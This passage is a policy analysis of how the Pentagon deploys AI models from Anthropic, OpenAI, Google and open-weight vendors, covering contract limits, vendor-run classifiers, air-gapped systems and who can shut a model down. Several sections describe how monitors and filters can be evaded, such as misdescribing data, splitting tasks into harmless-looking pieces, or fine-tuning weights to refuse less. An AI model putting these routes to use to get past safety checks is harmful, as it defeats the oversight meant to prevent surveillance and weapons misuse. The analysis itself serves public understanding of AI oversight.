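This helps explain why the two sides fought so hard over contract terms that Anthropic could not enforce. Michael argued that the restrictions gave the company an "operational veto". The evidence in California suggests it had no technical veto, but a department that meant to honour its contracts would have given up some freedom of action by accepting the restrictions. For Anthropic, the contract was the only safeguard aimed specifically at the two uses it feared, because it could not reliably train Claude to identify them and the monitor could not stop them.

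Anthropic says it has never tried to use the policy to exert authority over a customer. Amodei told the Pentagon he knew of no case in which the restrictions had obstructed a military operation. This is only limited evidence, because he could know of such a case only if someone reported it to him.

### An executive's question and a strike Amodei could not describe

On two known occasions, someone at Anthropic faced the question of how the military was using Claude in practice.

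In the first, an Anthropic executive spoke to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational support software. According to a declaration Michael signed on 17 March 2026, the executive questioned whether it was proper to have used Claude in a particular operation. The California court's order names neither the executive nor the software company. The judge could not tell from the administrative record whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the task, objected on moral or legal grounds, or had another concern. Michael identified nothing Anthropic did to stop the use. Before the Pentagon acted against Anthropic, Amodei confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to the use, and the government did not dispute this.

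The D.C. Circuit majority took a more serious view of what appears to be the same episode. It described a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas operation, and said the dispute left the Pentagon uncertain whether Claude would perform "as needed and intended".

According to Ramasamy, Anthropic had no way to shut the model down remotely, so that uncertainty could not have been about a shutdown. The Pentagon might more reasonably have worried that its testers had missed a refusal trained into the model, that a nervous contractor would stop using it, or that Anthropic would not supply the next version. These are real risks for a military customer, but none would let Anthropic interfere with an operation under way.

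The episode also shows how little Anthropic could see of its model's use. A vendor that hosts its own model can check its logs for a suspected breach, but this executive had to ask another company, and the question got back to the Pentagon. Michael then wrote in his memo of 2 March that the question had compounded Anthropic's "hostile posture", and that the contract had clearly permitted the use. When a vendor can learn how its model is used only by asking, a customer can close off that source by treating questions as hostility.

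On the second occasion, Amodei told Bloomberg in an interview that he did not know whether the military had used Claude in a particular strike. He was not under oath, and as a chief executive he might have had reasons to avoid the question, but his answer fits the sworn evidence, since Anthropic receives no prompts or risk scores from which he could have found out. If the strike had involved a use that the contract prohibited, Anthropic would have had no record of its own to show it.

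### How the talks over "any lawful use" failed

According to Anthropic, the Pentagon raised no objection to the usage restrictions until September 2025, when the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon then demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Anthropic argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. An official could comply with every statute and still use Claude to assemble far more information about Americans than lawmakers had foreseen, so a promise to stay within the law would not meet the objection. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because it did not believe Claude was yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill civilians or American troops.

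The Pentagon's position was that the law, not its suppliers, should set the limits. Hegseth made this department policy on 9 January 2026 with an "any lawful use" order in his AI strategy memorandum, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". After that, an agreement that kept Anthropic's two restrictions would have required an exception to the order, since each restriction could forbid something lawful.

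Amodei did not dispute who was in charge of military operations. He wrote to Michael on 15 January that Anthropic's proposals were based on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

#### The disputed telephone call

Michael later gave a more alarming account of what Anthropic wanted, writing in his March memo that the company had asserted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He explained this in a declaration of 24 March, saying that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its two restrictions.

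Anthropic denies ever saying it wanted an approval role, and says it proposed contract language stating that it would have no veto over operations. The California court found no evidence that the company had tried to restrict operational decisions beyond the usage policies. The judge read Michael's claim as stemming from Anthropic's offer to allow exceptions.

Both sides may have been describing the same offer. Anthropic would have seen an exception as softening an absolute ban, while to an official imagining a missile attack, having to call a company in San Francisco would have looked like a veto. But the call would only have been a request for legal permission. If an officer had skipped it, or nobody had answered, and the officer had used Claude anyway, that might have put the Pentagon or its contractor in breach of contract, but Anthropic still could not have stopped Claude.

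#### The February deadline

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, according to Sarah Heck, the company's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute. He also said the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none of them would ever hold a veto over it.

He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or consider using the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile because they treat Claude as both a danger to exclude and a necessity to requisition.

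Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation a little over an hour later.

Michael and Amodei kept exchanging draft contract language for several more days. On the morning of 4 March, Michael wrote that he thought they were "very close here". Later that day, Anthropic received Hegseth's formal notice of the designation, dated 3 March.

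## OpenAI's classified cloud agreement: safeguards the vendor runs itself

On 27 February 2026, hours after Hegseth announced the designation of Anthropic, OpenAI signed an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Most public information about the terms comes from OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), posted the next day. OpenAI claimed the deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. Anthropic had handed over a model and relied on a contract to limit its use, whereas OpenAI said it would keep running the safeguards after delivery, which would let it "independently verify" that nobody had crossed its red lines.

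### The terms OpenAI has published

OpenAI lists three red lines for its military work: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring.

As a safeguard, OpenAI limited the deployment to the cloud, so the models run in data centres and not on "edge devices", computers in the field such as those inside drones. OpenAI runs the safety stack, updates its classifiers and keeps "full discretion" over it. The company says it will not supply a model without safety training. Its engineers with security clearances help government staff, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government breaks the terms.

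The clauses OpenAI published are looser than its red lines. The Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes". The weapons clause bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The original surveillance clause ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), that wording would have let the Pentagon use location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers.

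After a backlash from employees and the public, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language to the agreement on 2 March that forbids intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon accepts that this ban covers deliberate tracking with commercially acquired personal data.

OpenAI also reported that the Pentagon had promised to keep its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), from using the service without a new agreement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said such use would require "a follow-on modification" to the contract, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The promise appears in OpenAI's description of the changes but not in the new clauses it quoted.

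OpenAI maintains that the contract locks in today's surveillance and weapons rules, so loosening them later would not widen what the Pentagon may do. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argued from Supreme Court precedent and a leading treatise on contracts that this appears to be wrong. The published wording gives them some support, because it cites only one dated document, a January 2023 Pentagon directive on testing autonomous systems, and otherwise refers to "applicable law" and "Department policy" without fixing a version. Amodei said in a memo to Anthropic's staff that Hegseth can change the policy on human control by himself, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*.

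OpenAI also does not necessarily control the machines. When it signed, its models were not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. On 17 March OpenAI announced that it would sell access to defence and other agencies through Amazon's cloud unit, AWS, for classified and unclassified work. Reuters reported that this would support the Pentagon agreement. On Amazon's commercial Bedrock service, AWS monitors the customers. To run its own classifiers on Amazon's classified machines, OpenAI would need a different division of labour with Amazon, and the published terms contain no description of one.

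### What it takes to verify a red line

An analyst at a military command might upload a file of phone locations that the government bought from a broker and ask the model which phones were near a building on three evenings. This is ordinary intelligence work if the phones belong to foreign soldiers, but if they belong to Americans at political meetings, it may be part of the mass surveillance that OpenAI says it will not allow. OpenAI could detect and stop the prohibited use only if four conditions were met.

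| What has to happen | Do the published terms secure it? |
|---|---|
| A monitor that OpenAI controls reads the request and the file | Largely: OpenAI runs and updates the classifiers |
| The monitor, or a person, knows the context that makes the use forbidden | No |
| An alert reaches someone who is free to act on it | Partly: cleared OpenAI staff are "in the loop", with unspecified authority |
| That person, or the software, can stop the use | Partly: OpenAI controls the filters and claims a right to terminate |

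#### Reading the request

OpenAI's classifiers should process the traffic, but people at OpenAI may not be able to see it. In its statement, the company doesn't specify who can open the logs, how long they are kept, or whether classifier scores may leave the classified network. If the scores have to stay on that network, OpenAI's ordinary monitoring team can't see them, and only its cleared staff could follow up on an alert.

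Updates face a similar obstacle. When OpenAI improves a classifier, someone responsible for the classified network would normally have to approve the new version before it could run there. OpenAI may therefore not control when a new classifier takes effect, even if it decides what the classifier detects.

This is still much more than Anthropic had with Claude Gov, whose monitor records risk scores that Anthropic cannot read. A vendor that sees traffic over weeks can also notice patterns that no single request reveals. For example, one question about phones near a building means little, but ten thousand with coordinates in Ohio would be hard to explain as foreign intelligence.

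#### Knowing the context

According to Amodei's memo, a model cannot determine from its input whether a human will review its answer, whether the data come from Americans or foreigners, or whether the people concerned agreed to share them. Amodei writes that users can often get past a refusal by simply "misinforming the model about the data it is analyzing". A classifier given the same text has the same weakness. In the analyst's case, the file might contain only device numbers, times and codes in place of locations.

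OpenAI's engineers could supply some of the context that the software lacks. A contract document dated 27 February, which The Intercept obtained, allows the company's staff to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations. An engineer who helped build the analyst's tool might well know what it was for. But these engineers are there to help the military use the system, and they would learn little about a programme they were not asked to support.

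Even someone who knew all the facts might not be able to say whether the analyst had broken the contract. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, points out that the government has long treated "surveillance" as collecting data, not searching data it already holds, so the analyst's question might not count as surveillance. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" add more ambiguity. US Special Operations Command once bought bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of those users were American, the military would have acquired the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without deliberately tracking any of them.

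The ban on use by intelligence agencies has the same difficulty. Laperruque asks what happens in a joint task force that includes NSA staff, or when the NSA asks another part of the Pentagon to run a task on its behalf. OpenAI might recognise an NSA account, but it would have more trouble recognising a question that an army analyst typed for the NSA.

#### Getting an alert to someone free to act

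OpenAI's cleared researchers are the obvious people to receive an alert. OpenAI says they will "help improve systems over time", which suggests they will work on the software more than police the customer. Secrecy rules would also limit what they could tell colleagues who lack the right clearance, including those who decide whether to confront the Pentagon.

Altman told employees at a staff meeting, "You do not get to make operational decisions," according to *Military AI Policy by Contract*, an analysis by a procurement law scholar (Tillipman, 2026). The remark leaves open whether a researcher who saw a breach could suspend the account or would have to report it to the officers who had ordered the work.

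An alert could instead go to an inspector general or a congressional committee with cleared staff, but the published terms don't provide for this. In August OpenAI announced an initiative to give oversight bodies expertise and tools for monitoring the use of AI in national security (*OpenAI's Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*). This could help them interpret alerts if they had a way to receive them.

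#### Stopping the use

A filter can block a request before the model answers. Tillipman considers this potentially the most meaningful protection in the deal because, unlike a contract dispute, it works in the moment. But if a filter blocks a lawful request, the Pentagon can cite its right to use the model for "all lawful purposes" and OpenAI can cite its discretion over the stack. The published clauses do not resolve this conflict. Hegseth's January order on AI contracts told the department to use models free from usage-policy constraints that may limit lawful military work, and Tillipman thinks one can reasonably read this to cover filters and refusals as well as contract terms.

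Altman described OpenAI's position as a matter of bargaining power, hoping the government would want the best models enough to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". According to ChatAI's *OpenAI Secures Deal to Deploy AI Models on Pentagon’s Classified Networks* (2026), he also told staff that the government would not force OpenAI to override a model's refusal.

Termination is slower and less certain. OpenAI says it could end the agreement "as with any contract", but Tillipman explains that standard federal procurement rules usually require a contractor to keep working during a dispute and seek money afterwards. Many of the Pentagon's AI deals appear to be "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside those rules and give a vendor only the termination rights it negotiated. Anthropic's 2025 prototype deal was one. OpenAI's classified agreement is probably another,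 because papers obtained by The Intercept show it as an amendment to OpenAI's own prototype deal from summer 2025. OpenAI has not published the clause that would show what termination rights it has.

The government might also refuse to let OpenAI withdraw. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic told the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready. OpenAI could face the same response. By October the military was relying more broadly on OpenAI's models, according to press reports cited in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026). As that reliance grows, losing the models would hurt the military more, which strengthens OpenAI's threat to leave but also gives the government more reason to stop it from leaving.

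#### Weapons and the cloud

OpenAI's argument about autonomous weapons depends less on monitoring than on the cloud-only rule, which it says makes fully autonomous weapons impossible because they would need the model on an edge device. The rule does exclude a drone that carries its own copy of the model and keeps working after losing contact. But a model in a data centre could still choose a target and send the coordinates to a weapon with a working data link. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) notes that cloud networks can potentially run automated decision-making systems, though they are also easier to cut off if something goes wrong. The cloud-only rule therefore narrows the danger and leaves a server that someone could stop, but it does not prove that a human approves each strike.

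### "Safety theater" or better than a promise?

Shortly after OpenAI announced its deal, Amodei sent a 1,600-word memo to more than 2,000 employees, and it soon leaked. He judged safeguards like OpenAI's to be "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" when applied to military work. He also described Palantir offering Anthropic a classifier that would supposedly block certain uses. He thought Palantir had assumed that Anthropic's problem was unhappy employees who needed placating. A person with knowledge of OpenAI's plans told The Information that OpenAI was not working with Palantir on its Pentagon business. Amodei later apologised for the memo, Fortune (2026) reported.

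OpenAI argued that its rivals had fewer safeguards. It said other labs had reduced or removed their guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies, which is a fair description of Claude Gov. Unlike a usage policy, a filter can stop an officer from looking up a former spouse even if the officer has not read the contract.

Amodei's criticism is strongest where the Pentagon itself has approved a forbidden programme. Pentagon staff would then have a reason to get round OpenAI's filters, and could describe the data however they like, split the work into harmless-looking pieces and insist that the whole is lawful. But this problem is equally serious for Anthropic's approach, which would have given the company clearer prohibitions but no way to detect violations.

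The contract's wording also determines what a monitor should look for. Amodei wrote that near the end of Anthropic's talks, the Pentagon offered to accept the company's terms if it deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". He said the phrase exactly matched the use Anthropic feared most. OpenAI's March addition covers commercially acquired data, but only for deliberate tracking. OpenAI thus has better means of enforcement but a narrower rule to enforce, at least on the published text.

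### The contract papers

The documents from The Intercept's lawsuit allow only a partial check of OpenAI's account. The "System Oversight" section of the 27 February amendment for classified networks is fully redacted. It could contain the powers OpenAI advertised, or it could give the oversight role to the Pentagon.

None of the released papers for Google or xAI has a section with that heading, so OpenAI may have negotiated something its rivals did not. But the comparison is uneven, because The Intercept received OpenAI's classified-network amendment and was still waiting for the equivalent papers from the other companies.

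Another document caused a dispute about refusals. A version of OpenAI's contract numbered P00003 required the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defined as models "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to the contents of P00003. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* sets out what happened when its reporters asked about the clause:

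- OpenAI said it had never agreed to the wording. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier Pentagon draft, and that the department had removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it.
- The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation. Days after that, the lawyer said it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, with no definite date.
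- A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, suggested that it might be a draft but said he was unsure what it was or why the department had released it. He promised a full explanation and then stopped replying. A department spokesperson later said the phrase was in no active contract with OpenAI.

The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received were marked as drafts. But both parties deny that the phrase survived into the final contract, and OpenAI's denial is specific enough to embarrass the company if the actual text contradicts it. The amendment of 27 February has the same heading about mission models, but officials redacted everything beneath it. The papers establish that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refused, but not that OpenAI promised one.

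Such a promise would not necessarily have removed every safeguard, because a model with few trained refusals can still run behind strict filters. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" likely meant little or no safeguards on the model itself. Military users do need fewer refusals. When The Intercept asked the consumer version of ChatGPT to help prioritise drone strikes, it declined. The danger is that with fewer refusals in the weights, preventing misuse depends almost entirely on the safety stack, which outsiders can't inspect.

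### What has changed since March

OpenAI had not finished working out the safeguards when it announced them. On 4 March its head of US national security policy, Connie LaRossa, said their terms "are still being negotiated". The Decoder reported that open questions, including the technical safety mechanisms, would be settled during a three-month implementation period. OpenAI's claim that it could verify compliance with its red lines was therefore partly a prediction. In late July, after that period should have ended, OpenAI's public statement still had its March text and did not describe what the two sides had built.

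On 1 May the Pentagon announced new agreements with OpenAI and other companies. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reported that the department had deployed OpenAI's tools for military scenarios and could now extend them to everyday operations. It is unclear whether OpenAI's February terms cover all the added work. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some of the companies were still finalising details at the time. Evans later told The Intercept that the signed agreement still reflected the three red lines.

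In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The NSA has a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing models, though the deputy director did not say which companies take part. OpenAI could let the NSA test its models for dangers without letting it use them to analyse intercepted messages. The exclusion OpenAI announced in March applied to use of its services under the Pentagon contract.

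### Google and xAI

Google amended its own Pentagon contract on 27 April to allow classified work. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the amendment and said it included API access. An API normally connects a customer to the vendor's servers, but The Next Web reported that the Pentagon would reach Google's software on air-gapped classified networks. The term "API access" therefore does not show who runs the machines or reads the logs.

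The more detailed terms come from a report in The Information, which other outlets repeated. Reuters wrote that the deal lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". According to Tom's Hardware, the deal requires Google to help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks, and gives it no right to "veto lawful government operational decision-making". Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, described the same terms in a public post and called them "shameful" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Turner may have had inside knowledge or been reacting to the report.

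OpenAI's deal differs from Google's mainly in who has the power to change the filters. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasted Google's obligation to adjust its settings with the "full discretion" that OpenAI claims. Google's filters may still catch a Pentagon employee acting alone, but they offer little protection against a programme that the Pentagon has approved, because the department can ask Google to change any filter that blocks it.

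Google's contract also states that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without proper human oversight and control, PYMNTS reported. "Should not" is weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's March addition, and Turner called Google's wording aspirational, with no legal restrictions. A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the consensus against such uses. Google can still decline work before it begins. After an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms.

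By the end of February, xAI had a deal to run Grok on the Pentagon's classified cloud. Later reports put the deal's terms in the same "any lawful" category as Google's and OpenAI's, but xAI's policy on filters is not publicly known. Altman expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." If he is right, the Pentagon could respond to an unwelcome OpenAI filter by sending the request to another vendor's model.

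## Air-gapped machines and open-weight models: when the agency holds the copy

On 1 May 2026, days after Google amended its contract, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks, at IL6 and IL7. They were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, SpaceX (which now includes xAI), the chipmaker NVIDIA and the startup Reflection. Emil Michael said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", Breaking Defense reported. He had therefore signed up proprietary model companies, infrastructure companies and, in what he called a new effort for the department, "open source" suppliers.

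NVIDIA and Reflection fit that last description, since both publish the weights of their models. The Pentagon has not published the terms of the agreements, but Fortune reports that NVIDIA, Microsoft and Amazon accepted terms similar to Google's, which include no right to veto lawful operations. A supplier of open weights gives up little by accepting such terms, because it has no technical means of vetoing anything.

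All these companies' products can run on networks with no connection to the internet. An air gap stops a vendor from sending a command from outside, but the vendor may still have staff inside the network, and the agency may not have its own copy of the model.

### Microsoft's secret clouds

Microsoft put GPT-4 into an isolated cloud for top-secret work in 2024. DefenseScoop reported that GPT-4o later became available there, after 26 more Microsoft products were approved under Intelligence Community Directive 503, the intelligence agencies' standard for authorising computer systems. According to Microsoft, DISA separately authorised the Azure OpenAI service for secret data at IL6. In January 2026 Microsoft added GPT-5.2 to both its Secret and Top Secret clouds, according to its *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government Secret and Top Secret* (2026).

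Microsoft calls both clouds air-gapped, but agencies still send requests over a classified network to a service that Microsoft runs. They receive answers but never the weights file, so Microsoft can protect the weights from them the same way it does in its commercial cloud. Agencies also have no offline licence to renew, because Microsoft controls the accounts.

Before an agency can use a new version, Microsoft has to bring the model across the air gap and install it, and the government has to authorise its use on classified data. Microsoft does not explain in its announcement how it transfers the files. It credits customer demand with speeding up the release of GPT-5.2.

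The air gap therefore does not prevent a shutdown. Microsoft employees in Washington State cannot reach the model remotely, but cleared staff who run the servers can stop it. OpenAI would have to ask Microsoft to act, as it would in Azure Government.

### Gemini on Google's air-gapped racks

Google installs its air-gapped product in the customer's own building. The product has US authorisation for secret and top-secret missions, according to Shirodkar (2025), the Google executive then in charge of it, and runs on hardware that Google supplies.

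Google's published terms do not let an agency that buys these racks own a copy of Gemini. The agency can license much of the product's other software and run it without Google's help, but Gemini comes only as part of a "Google-Operated Solution". The agency has no licence to the model itself. It may send Gemini requests through an API but may not download any part of the model.

Google described its Pentagon deal as API access, although the software reportedly runs on air-gapped networks. Both can be true, because an API can connect an analyst to a server in the same building as well as to a distant data centre. If the Pentagon bought the standard product, Google would also operate it on the Pentagon's own premises, though a contract of that size may well have its own terms.

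#### What Google can learn from inside

Even with an operator on site, staff at the vendor's headquarters may not see what the model is asked. Google's support terms give the agency control over all access to its data and require it to keep that data and other confidential information out of any request for help. If Gemini gives a dangerous answer to a classified question, the agency can report the problem but may have to leave out the question.

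#### Getting updates through the gap

Somebody has to carry each update inside on a portable drive and check it. Under Google's *Software support and deprecation policy*, the operator must install each new feature or minor version within 60 days of publication, or 120 at the latest. Operators can skip small patches to catch up, but they must install every minor version in order. The agency's administrators have to schedule maintenance time for updates, so they can delay one by not scheduling it.

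Customers who run the licensed software themselves have a shorter contractual deadline to update, 30 days after Google's notice. Neither document describes a mechanism for stopping a system whose operator missed the deadline. Google can end support for the old version and disclaims liability for any harm caused by not updating.

Google can change the rules for using an air-gapped system without visiting the site. Its terms incorporate a prohibited-use policy from a public web page, "as may be updated from time to time". An update could put an agency in breach overnight, even though its software would keep running as before. The Pentagon's "any lawful government purpose" clause presumably prevents this in its own case.

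#### Keeping the weights from the customer

Contract terms provide much of the protection for Google's models on customer premises. The agency must limit access to a small group of "Designated Persons", keep access logs, restrict external storage devices, lock the rooms and track who has custody of the disks. It must also tell Google promptly about a breach. If it fails in these duties, Google may immediately suspend the agency's use of the models.

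SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the air-gapped platform also supports confidential computing on both ordinary processors and GPUs. This technique keeps data encrypted in memory while a chip works on it, so even an administrator of the machine has trouble reading it. It can protect a customer's prompts or a vendor's weights.

Google describes how it uses the technique for weights in a different product, the *connected* version of Gemini, which also runs on the customer's premises. The model sits inside "confidential virtual machines", and the server must keep proving to Google over the internet that it is running approved software, a process called remote attestation. Google says that if the connection drops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns.

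Google could therefore switch off the connected version without sending a command, by no longer completing the check. The same design would be useless to an agency that expects to lose its connection in a crisis, and an air-gapped system could never pass the check. Researchers have proposed hardware locks that would work offline, but Google's terms for the air-gapped product include no such lock. Cirrascale, a cloud company that resells Gemini on Google's platform, offers both connected and fully air-gapped versions, so a buyer needs to confirm which one it is ordering.

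Google's portable air-gapped appliance would protect a model's weights much less well. It weighs about 100 pounds, can be carried by two people, and can run in a tent. According to Google, the customer handles updates and monitoring, and can hold the disk encryption keys. The customer also has credentials for the underlying operating system, and Google warns that the customer's own programs could change that system's settings. The listed services include translation, speech recognition and text scanning, but not Gemini. A vendor that wanted to keep its weights secret would not willingly put them on a machine under those terms, though Google may have left Gemini out for other reasons, such as the size of the hardware.

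### Nemotron, Beam and other open weights

An agency can hold its own copy of an open-weight model. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, the company publishes the weights of its Nemotron models, along with the training data and recipes, for deployment "across edge, cloud, and data center environments". NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments* describes a Palantir product for US agencies that includes Nemotron. An agency that uses this product may depend on Palantir, though not on NVIDIA, to run the model.

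Reflection signed its Pentagon agreement before it had released any model to the public. It released its first, Beam, on 16 October 2026, and published the model's weights and post-training recipes (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*). Reflection also has a deal to supply the US Department of Energy with models that the department can customise for its own data (Axios, 2026, *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission*).

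An agency that wanted to run Beam itself would go through roughly these steps:

1. Someone downloads the weights on a connected machine. The agency need not tell Reflection that the copy is for a secret network.
2. They check that the files are intact and carry them inside.
3. The agency's staff install the model on their own servers, with whatever filters and logs they choose. Beam has 501 billion parameters, so at one byte each the weights alone take up about 500 gigabytes, which calls for a server with several GPUs.
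4. The agency tests the system and decides whether to approve it.

After that, Reflection has no technical power over the copy. It can't see the prompts, since none of them pass through its machines. It can publish a better version, but the agency decides whether to download it. It can't revoke access because there is no account to close, and the weights are only numbers, which don't expire and can be used without contacting anyone. Beam would keep working even if Reflection went bankrupt.

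The agency can also change the model. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) notes that organisations can fine-tune open-weight models, meaning train them further, on their own data. The Pentagon's testers had to accept Claude Gov's trained refusals or send the model back to Anthropic, but an agency that holds a model's weights can train it to refuse less.

Reflection's chief executive says, "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open" (Constantin (2026), in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*). An industry letter similarly argued that open weights would give Americans more control over technology they rely on (Microsoft (2026)). Its signatories include Microsoft, NVIDIA, Reflection and Palantir (NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*), all of which stand to sell something alongside the free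 weights. But they are right on the narrow question of who can switch the model off, provided the agency has its own hardware and people who can run it. Otherwise, that power passes to whichever contractor provides them.

#### What the licence can still do

Open weights usually come with a licence. NVIDIA, for example, released Nemotron 3 under its own Open Model License, according to Invezz's *Nvidia unveils Nemotron 3* (2025). A licence can require the user to credit the maker, forbid certain uses, or end if the user breaks its conditions. On a secret network, a licence, like Anthropic's usage policy, may restrain people who know about it, but the vendor is unlikely to discover a breach.

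A vendor of open weights has more influence over its future models than over the copies agencies already hold. It can sell support, and it can also stop releasing open weights. Axios reports that Thinking Machines, which released an open-weight model called Inkling in July 2026, has not committed to making its later models open. An agency could keep Inkling forever, but its successor might be available only through the vendor's servers.

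### When the vendor ends the contract

Suppose each vendor decides to stop serving an agency. The software and the law can then point in different directions.

| Deployment | What the running system would do | What the agreement would require |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 in Microsoft's secret clouds | Stop answering once Microsoft closed the account or shut down the model | Whatever notice the agency's contract gives it |
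| Gemini on air-gapped racks | Keep answering until someone on site stopped it | The agency stops using Gemini and deletes it from every system |
| An open-weight model on the agency's machines | Keep answering | Usually nothing, unless the agency has broken the licence |

Gemini is the least clear-cut case. Google's operators have access to the racks and could shut the model down, but the racks are in a government building and the agency issues the passes. The agency could keep Gemini by cancelling the operators' access before they reached the server room. The model would keep running without patches or expert help, and Google would be unable to monitor it.

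Google's terms have a special clause for governments. When its order ends, a government customer must delete or destroy any Google models it has received, and an agency that kept them would be in breach. This includes versions of Gemini that the agency has fine-tuned on its own data. Google promises never to use those versions, even after the contract ends, but it owns the intellectual property in them.

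Google could sue, though a lawsuit might not stop the government from using the model. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, a copyright owner whose work the US government infringes can recover money but cannot get an injunction. The government might decide that a model it needed for a military operation was worth the damages. A private company that infringed the copyright would risk an injunction.

Most agencies would probably comply, because they buy many other things from Google and because government lawyers dislike knowingly breaching an agreement. But a vendor can't count on this in the kind of emergency in which a government most wants to keep a model.

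### What isolation costs

When an agency seals its system, no vendor can interrupt the model during an operation, whether deliberately or through a billing error. But the agency takes on work the vendor would otherwise do, and it gives up some things it can't replace.

#### Missed fixes

Google supports each minor version of its air-gapped software for one year from its publication date. A site that takes the full 120 days to install a version has about eight months of support left. Once support ends, the old version may stay available for a while so that customers can upgrade from it, but Google no longer patches it. Operators can't skip minor versions, so a site that falls far behind has to install each one it missed to catch up.

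Updates can bring their own problems. Google's July release notes for version 1.16.2 list new network controls and known faults, including one that can make the deletion of a computing cluster hang (Google, 2026). A connected customer can look up a workaround in minutes, but on a sealed network someone has to look it up outside and bring the answer in.

No one is obliged to give the agency patches for an open-weight model. If researchers find a flaw in Beam or in the software that serves it, the agency's own staff have to notice and decide what to do.

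#### Ageing models

Microsoft announced GPT-5.6 for Azure Government in September 2026 but did not mention its Secret and Top Secret clouds, which had received GPT-5.2 in January. Microsoft may have updated those clouds without announcing it, but based on public information, they were several versions behind Azure Government.

In Azure Government, retirement dates at least force agencies to upgrade. For example, Microsoft plans to retire GPT-5.1 there on 15 May 2027. An agency with its own copy of a model has no such deadline and could still be using it years later out of habit.

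Agencies that insist on American open-weight models give up some capability from the start. Reflection released Beam a day after Meta released the larger Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. On the companies' own published scores, neither model matched the best Chinese open models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line tasks (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*).

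Government AI can lag because it lacks features, as well as because its models are old. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites a US official who said that 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features on GenAI.mil, such as API access and tools for building agents. This is one anonymous person's estimate, and GenAI.mil is an unclassified portal. On a sealed network, each of those features would also have to cross the air gap.

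#### Less outside scrutiny

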